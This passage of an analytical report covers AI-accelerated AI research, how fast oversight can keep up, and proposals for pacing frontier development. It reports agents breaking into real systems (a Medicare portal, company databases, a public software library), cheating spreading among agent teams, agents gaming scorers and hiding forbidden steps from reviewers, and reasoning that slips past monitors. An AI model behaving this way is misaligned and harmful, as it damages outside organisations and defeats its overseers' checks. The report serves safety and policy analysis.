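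The number of agents made it hard to find out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, often many millions of tokens each. During six days at OpenAI they used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the material. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them about the agents, some of which were its own copies. Their agreement also excluded the events in May and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

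Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts on a German site, using it to communicate during a web-search task. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI employees had known about the incident for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters revealed it. Without the Reuters report, it might have stayed secret. Any list of incidents therefore leaves out an unknown number that companies have missed or kept to themselves.

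### How cheating spreads

Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. tbreak, a technology news site, reports that one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and that fake solutions then spread through a shared library to the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, but skybrian writes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody was reading the complaints. The harm was limited to worthless proofs.

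Observing a single group can't show how much the agents influenced one another, since they might all have found the same loophole independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this influence in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In the basic set-up, agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass that test.

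Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat. Seeing the system reject the cheat did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, about code being accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated. Teamwork therefore didn't cause the higher initial rate, and small changes in wording might also alter the figures for how cheating spreads.

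The basic set-up also gave agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because honest code failed the faulty test. In ordinary work, an agent may rarely have to choose between cheating and failing the test, or see a list of other agents' cheats marked "accepted".

The Hugging Face agents behaved similarly. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. But those 533 were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and most had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat. A few read the messages, judged the attack to be wrong and refused to take part. From this and two other cases, Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group.

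### One agent is enough

An agent doesn't need a group to break into a real system. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
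|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

The agent read some internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the same about personal information when he revealed the breach, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Nobody stopped the agent, because its run was over long before anyone knew about it. The delay could still have caused harm, because somebody else might have found the same weakness during the nearly three months when the agency didn't know about it.

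OpenAI discovered the breach while searching through billions of past training and test runs. The scale of its operations may explain part of the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when the company knew about the breach and hadn't told the agency. OpenAI then wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations during six of these runs. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

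The harm varied between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

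In August the company found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In each of the seven runs across the four cases, a single copy worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours and did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence.

Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins mainly to operational mistakes. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and none stopped after recognising that it was real. The runs shared the same weights and made the same mistake without communicating.

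Automatic checks could be much faster than Anthropic's review. The software library's security system removed Mythos 5's program after about an hour. But the new monitors Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed this case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

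### Speed, numbers or neither

| Case | Scale | Duration | Time until people noticed | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | One trading program | 45 minutes | Minutes | Speed |
| GPT-4o update | About 500 million weekly users | About four days | About two days | Numbers |
| DeepMind's mathematics agents | 100 agents | 27 minutes to spread | Unknown | Both |
| Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents, 700 in the attack | About five days | Two days or less at Hugging Face, eight at OpenAI | Numbers |
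| Medicare portal | One agent | One early morning | Up to 54 days | Neither |
| Anthropic's four cases | Seven separate runs | 10 to 34 hours each | Up to about seven months | Neither |

Only Knight's losses and DeepMind's fake proofs built up too quickly for people to investigate before acting. In the other AI cases, a person could have limited the damage by checking the right evidence once a day. The formula for the number of acts before a stop includes detection delay as well as speed and number of copies, and the delay was by far the largest of the three in the Medicare and Anthropic cases.

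The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared discoveries and divided the work, so the attack would probably have been smaller with fewer of them. But a break-in doesn't require many agents. Single copies of Claude managed several, though against poorly protected systems.

These cases give only limited support to the claim that speed defeats oversight, but they are also poor evidence that oversight is adequate. People missed or dismissed warnings that lasted for weeks, and faster agents would leave them less time. Cerebras measured a 5.6-fold speed-up on professional tasks. If the Hugging Face agents had worked that much faster, a day's warning would have become a little over four hours. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. That response would still be fast enough if the monitor was switched on.

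## Can safety work speed up as well?

The monitor that could have warned OpenAI more than a day before the Hugging Face breach is an AI system. A company can run it as fast as the agents it watches, and in as many copies as its chips allow. It can do the same with software that tests new models and with AI agents that do *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If all of these speed up along with the systems they check, checks no longer run at human pace, so the third premise of the argument for worry is false.

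AI could greatly speed up safety work. Checking just 1% of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would keep 5,200 people busy. If an AI monitor spent 1,000 tokens on each decision, checking all of them would take a trillion tokens, about a tenth of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. A better model is also a better checker, and its developer can use it for testing and monitoring as soon as training ends.

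### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment research. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this by having a small, weak model label examples, some of them wrongly, and training a stronger model on those labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

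PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right after learning from correct labels. A PGR of 0.25 then means the strong model reaches 65%, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches 80%, so the weak teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents shared findings on a forum and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, because otherwise they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

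The comparison makes the agents look better than they are. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training tools, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

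A second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more kinds of misbehaviour. Its ten faults included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several public tests. For all ten faults, the top method also reduced the fault on a test that the copies had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

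Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably improved it. The cost difference is easier to interpret. Five agents working the full 48 hours cost about $960 at $4 an hour each, excluding the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

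AI systems can therefore already do some safety research quickly and cheaply, at least when a computer can score the result.

### Reading what a model doesn't write

Automated auditing looks for bad behaviour without a fixed list of questions. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which an AI acts out scenarios over several turns to provoke the model into misbehaving. The agents' methods reduced misbehaviour in almost all of these audits too.

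Anthropic has also automated attacks on its own safeguards. It pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and the comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons.

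Many monitors depend on a model's written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers can look inside the model instead. A model produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes each token, but people can't read them directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of the model to describe the activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The reconstruction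 is accurate only if the description contains the information needed to recover the numbers.

Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, which an ordinary test can't detect. In another experiment, auditing agents with the translator investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents with other tools. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong.

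A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small program trained to recognise one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating) as it happens. A probe adds very little computation, so a company could run one on every copy.

Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams will probably get useful tools sooner this way, but they will have less time for slow, fundamental research.

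### Twenty-five years in a row

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, thinks the slow research matters most. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

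If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the 25 years of work that must be done in sequence. Bringing AI forward by two years would be fatal, even if the faster progress somehow completed all 900 years of divisible work. Under Amdahl's law, copying has the same limit, since a million copies working at human speed would still need 25 years for the sequential work.

Running AI researchers faster would shorten even work that can't be split among copies. At ten times human speed, a researcher could do 25 years of thinking in two and a half years. At the 57-fold speed in *AI 2027*, the same thinking would take just over five months. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger against adding copies than against speeding them up.

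It also holds to some extent against speed, because he doesn't think the 25 years consist only of calculation. He says a technical field often develops around slightly wrong concepts, and progress has to wait for newcomers who know enough to see the problem and are young enough to approach it differently. Copies of one model have all learned the same concepts from the same texts, so thinking faster might only bring them to the same dead end sooner.

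Soares accepts that people can divide up the study of how existing systems behave, and the experiments by Wen and Chen are mostly of that kind. One reader replied that engineering can be divided up well too, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. The answer was that wartime engineers know roughly what they are trying to build, whereas nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system even in principle.

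Another reader suggested that a complete theory may be unnecessary. If today's methods can align today's systems, those systems can help develop methods for slightly more capable ones, and so on. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". It works only if the methods stay ahead at every step, which may require companies to hold back a system they don't yet know how to align.

### Would anyone know if it had failed?

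That plan also requires someone to recognise success at each step. Researchers can measure a model's programming skill by counting how many of its programs work. Safety is harder to measure because they can't put the model in charge of a power station to see whether it causes a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict the real danger.

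Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, consider these judgements the weakest part of the plan. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they describe a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to estimate the probability that the next is secretly pursuing its own aims. Their main worry is that an estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if none of the agents meant to deceive anyone.

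One way to estimate the risk that a misaligned system goes undetected is to combine evidence from several tests. Suppose such a system has a one in ten chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it has a one in 100,000 chance of passing them all. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the system can tell when it is being tested, in which case it passes every test. The probability of passing all five is then at least 5%, about 5,000 times higher. A thousand more tests of the same kind would barely change it. Automated researchers could produce those thousand tests in a week, and the extra evidence might make people overconfident.

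Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because the experiment that reveals the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

The difficulty affects other research too. A company that wants an AI to plan its research also has to judge plans that nobody can score, and a test of whether an agent can do a month's work may take a long time to run. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes this as a source of comfort, because it slows capability research and gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. The comfort is limited, because mistakes may do less harm in other fields, and by the time AI can do science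 in general, an intelligence explosion may have used up most of the time for alignment.

### Helpers that cheat

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels off the agents' computers, but the agents could submit predictions and see the resulting score. The agents worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming questions, they ignored both models and ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

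Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it was checking. Since copies share faults, it may have missed cheating that a different reviewer would have noticed, so the 2.4% is better read as a minimum.

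The damage was small in these experiments because the researchers could run the final method on new tests. It would be greater where no such test exists. Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that AIs doing research may make errors no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being examined.

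Using more agents may make this worse. According to Anthropic's summary of one of its studies, teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Wen and colleagues suggest running thousands of automated researchers in parallel to compress months of work into hours. If the finding applies to these researchers, the company would get its safety research faster but have more reason to doubt it.

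### Ten times faster against three times faster

If safety research is harder to divide and check, it will probably speed up less than capability research. Suppose capability research runs ten times faster than today, safety research runs three times faster, and there is already a backlog of safety work that would take two years at today's pace.

At triple speed, safety researchers clear the backlog in eight months. In that time, capability research makes as much progress as it would in six years and eight months at today's pace. By the time the safety researchers finish, the systems they worked on are long out of date.

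Whether they are further behind depends on how much new safety work each advance creates. The last two columns give the backlog in years of work at today's pace, first if a year's worth of capability progress creates a full year of safety work, and then if it creates only a tenth of a year.

| Months | Capability progress (years) | Safety work done (years) | Backlog, one year created | Backlog, a tenth created |
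|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

In the first case, the backlog after a year would take three more years to clear even at triple speed, and it would still be growing. In the second case, the backlog is gone after a year. The backlog stays constant if each year's worth of capability progress creates 0.3 years of safety work.

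Nobody has measured that number. It would be low if safety methods carried over from one model to the next, as the agents' methods did when Chen and colleagues applied them to larger models. If each generation had new ways to misbehave or to hide misbehavior, the number would be high. The decline in written reasoning that Lindsey reports suggests a higher number, because it forces researchers to replace a monitoring method that used to work.

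A company can partly choose how much each kind of research speeds up. If λ is 0.5 for both, a tenfold speed-up takes 100 times as much research effort and a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much. The company could narrow the gap by moving AI researchers and chips from the faster kind of research to the slower one.

Small experiments cost so little that even a reluctant company could afford many of them. But the half-point result on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that methods also need testing on large models, which requires chips that companies also use to serve paying customers and train the next model. Outsiders can't easily see how much computing safety research gets, since Anthropic cancelled METR's planned check of how it divides its own. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with computing time, tax incentives or prizes if companies don't do enough.

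### Patches, vaccines and laws

Many safeguards come from outside the AI companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring perhaps a century of technological progress within a decade, but they don't expect everything else to go ten times faster. If a parliament still took two years to pass a law, twenty years' worth of new technology would arrive in that time.

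How much AI can speed up safety work also depends on the type of threat. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up both attack and defence in computer security, but can't speed up vaccination nearly as much. Even in computer security, a hospital with old computers may take months to install a fix that an AI wrote in minutes.

Suppose AI designs a vaccine against a new virus in a day, but making and distributing it takes six months. In that time, a virus whose cases double every week could spread from one person to 67 million. The order of discoveries matters too, because a model that can help design a virus may arrive before anyone has built reliable safeguards against that use.

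MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have to do more than align AI and leave every other problem to a well-aligned superintelligence. They think some problems can wait for its help, but not those that arise before it exists or that people can solve only while an early opportunity lasts. It also matters how soon decision-makers get such help and whether they use it, and people can start working on that now.

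Deciding exactly how to divide resources in space could probably wait, as long as nobody seizes them first. Protection against an AI-designed virus can't wait if models can design such a virus before they can stop it. Rules about who may control a superintelligent system can't wait either, because whoever controls the first one could use it to prevent anyone from making such rules.

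## What could buy more time?

Some safety work needs a fixed amount of calendar time, however many AI systems help with it. If the next system would arrive too soon, people have to slow its development. Ord mentions several possible restrictions on AI that improves AI, including close monitoring, limits on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses at certain capability levels and bans on particular methods. Companies could adopt these themselves, or governments could put them into law.

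The main proposals change different quantities:

| Proposal | What it changes | Who could apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Copies running when a fault first appears | Developer | Later revenue |
| Cap on copies or computing | Number of copies | Developer, data centre operator, government | Idle chips, slower research |
| Narrow permissions | Acts that nobody can undo, generation time | Developer, customer | Staff time for approvals |
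| Testing before internal deployment | Detection delay, generation time | Developer, outside testers, government | Weeks without the best model |
| Limit on capability gain per period | Generation time, or the gain in each generation | Government, companies by agreement | Slower progress |
| Agreed pause | Generation time | Companies or governments acting together | Delayed benefits |

### Fewer copies and narrower permissions

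Staged release is the cheapest of these options. The developer gives a new system to a few customers first and earns somewhat less in the early weeks. But the developer's own research agents can still use the system from the first day.

A cap on computing can cover that research too. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. A data centre could then stop research agents while still running a hospital's chatbot.

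Cutting the number of copies slows research less than cutting their speed by the same proportion. If λ is 0.5, halving the number of research agents halves the number of actions they take before they are stopped, but slows progress by only 29%. Running the same agents at half speed halves both the number of actions and the rate of progress. But a company under a rule that limited only the number of copies would have a reason to make each one faster, so a limit on total computing would be harder to get round.

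Permissions limit what the copies can do. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* simulates software research in which a superintelligent agent finishes 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 steps need slow authorisation, its advantage falls to 2.8 times. Both agents wait equally long for permission, but waiting makes up more of the superintelligent agent's total time because it wastes little time on dead ends.

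Approvals would affect AI research in a similar way. Suppose a company requires a person's approval at ten points in the development of each model, such as the start of the main training run, and each approval adds a day. A generation that would have taken 90 days then takes 100, and one that would have taken nine days takes 19. This works only if the agents can't get round the approvals, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that was supposed to isolate them.

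### Testing and waiting before internal use

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent testers to examine a system before a company uses it internally. Governments could also place auditors or supervisors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and banks.

Dario Amodei has moved towards similar rules over the past year. In June he called for mandatory testing for four kinds of risk, including loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he published an outline for a law, which Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or using one internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block internal training as well as public releases.

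The outline also includes a waiting period before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Fourteen days is long enough for the typical outside test, which has lasted about eight days, but not for a six-week test or the 20 working days in the European code of practice.

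Older models can continue the research during the wait, so the company loses fewer days of progress than it spends waiting. If the new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, 14 days with the old model achieve as much as nearly 11 days with the new one, so the company loses about three days of progress. A 90-day wait would set it back about three weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car.

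The 14-day wait may help more by giving safety research a head start than by slowing capability research. During the wait, Anthropic's safety and security staff can use the new model, but capability researchers can't. That would narrow the gap between the two kinds of research a little, if the safety staff have enough chips and know what to do with the time.

### A speed limit on progress

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. In their 17-month calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and later ones take less. If a rule allowed only one doubling every 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 40 months. The rule would not slow companies at first, but it would slow them more as research accelerated.

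Such a rule needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, and a company could make its models look weaker by testing them badly. Amodei's version would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. That would also require measuring safety, which is even harder to measure than capability.

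Generation time is easier to measure because it is counted in days. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each generation takes, especially the main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Reporting wouldn't slow anything down, but if the figure fell from 90 days to 30, a regulator would know that its own procedures had become too slow. Companies might still disagree about when one generation ends and the next begins.

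### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes its two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

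In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment a few days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

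The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting Cotra's reading of the evidence. METR's central estimate was almost exactly twofold, with a range on either side, so the public data couldn't show whether current models had crossed the threshold.

Amodei announced the practical steps on 30 November. Besides adopting the 14-day wait, Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It had paused general releases of new leading models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search.

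Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them. He also writes that no incident prompted the training delay. He presents the steps as a first move towards the law he proposes, which would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set different triggers. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for self-improvement applies if the company has a superhuman AI research scientist, or if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates, without giving a number. A company that had doubled its pace would therefore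 meet Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one, but could dispute whether it had met Google DeepMind's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check such claims only if they can see what happens inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would report incidents and examine the company's training process as well as its finished models. This mainly shortens detection delay, since nobody outside has to wait for a quarterly summary.

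Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received this access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Neither arrangement lets the evaluators stop a training run, a power that Amodei's proposed law would give to testers.

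### An option to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. They warn that capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't yet exist.

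In an open letter, employees at frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to use these tools yet, though ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter as a call to slow development. The limited request made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

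Company leaders went further in September, when the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, even if that meant somewhat less growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The official result was much weaker. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

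*AI 2040: Plan A*, a more ambitious plan, would delay superintelligence until 2040. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, argues that the delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises.

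In that plan, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The group's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with domestic rules. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction, so one country could begin without waiting for a treaty.

According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants companies to pause now until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, a six-week delay is far too short, and a plan that needs several years of negotiation would come too late.

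Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He fears authoritarian states would build the technology first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He nevertheless wants to slow down now. In his September essay he explains that he saw little point in this when others proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models misbehave in informative ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

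### Rivals, patients and favoured companies

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, Anthropic's six-week training delay uses up nearly half of it. A law that applied to every American company would leave their order unchanged, but Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A one-year pause in the United States alone could use up that whole lead.

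This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before they need one. A shared speed limit would also make falling slightly behind less dangerous. Ord points out that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of today's progress instead of three months.

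Delay would also harm people waiting for cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's pause would lead to many deaths. However, a rule that restricts only new leading models would still let doctors and scientists use existing ones. The loss would be the extra medical progress that newer models would have made possible, minus any that slow clinical trials would have delayed anyway.

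The power to slow research can itself do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that, under badly designed rules, a government could slow every company except a favourite. Companies also have an interest in how research is slowed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fixed thresholds and independent testers would leave officials and companies less discretion, but would also make mistakes harder to correct. The first thresholds are likely to be wrong because the field is moving fast.

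### The chips that pile up during a pause

Companies may keep buying chips during a pause. When the pause ends, they can run more copies of a new system on its first day than they could have before it. This unused capacity is called an *overhang*.

Suppose a company has a new system ready and enough chips to run a million copies, and its computing power triples every year. If it starts at once, it goes from 1 million copies to 3 million over a year, and people can see what goes wrong along the way. If it pauses first, it can start with 3 million copies after one year or 9 million after two. If researchers also used the one-year pause to make the system three times as efficient to run, the company could start with 9 million copies after that year.

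The extra copies also win back part of the delay. Suppose the system's copies do all the research, λ is 0.5, and a dangerous level of capability is three years away at the starting pace. Leaving out any further gains from better software, the times are:

| | Months until the dangerous level | Months between first use and that level | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 21.3 | 21.3 | none |
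| One-year pause, chips keep tripling | 26.6 | 14.6 | 5.3 months |
| One-year pause, no new chips until it ends | 33.3 | 21.3 | 12 months |

If the company keeps buying chips during a 12-month pause, the pause gains less than six months. People also get nearly seven months less experience with the system before the dangerous level arrives. The overhang makes the pause less valuable, but the pause still postpones the danger.

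A government could avoid most of the problem by capping the number of copies, without banning chip purchases. If the company had to restart with a million copies and add more at the old rate, the times would be the same as in the last row. Meanwhile, the company could use its spare chips to serve customers with older models or do safety research. The cap would be hard to maintain because two-thirds of the company's chips would be ready for the new system and every competitor would want to be the first to use them.

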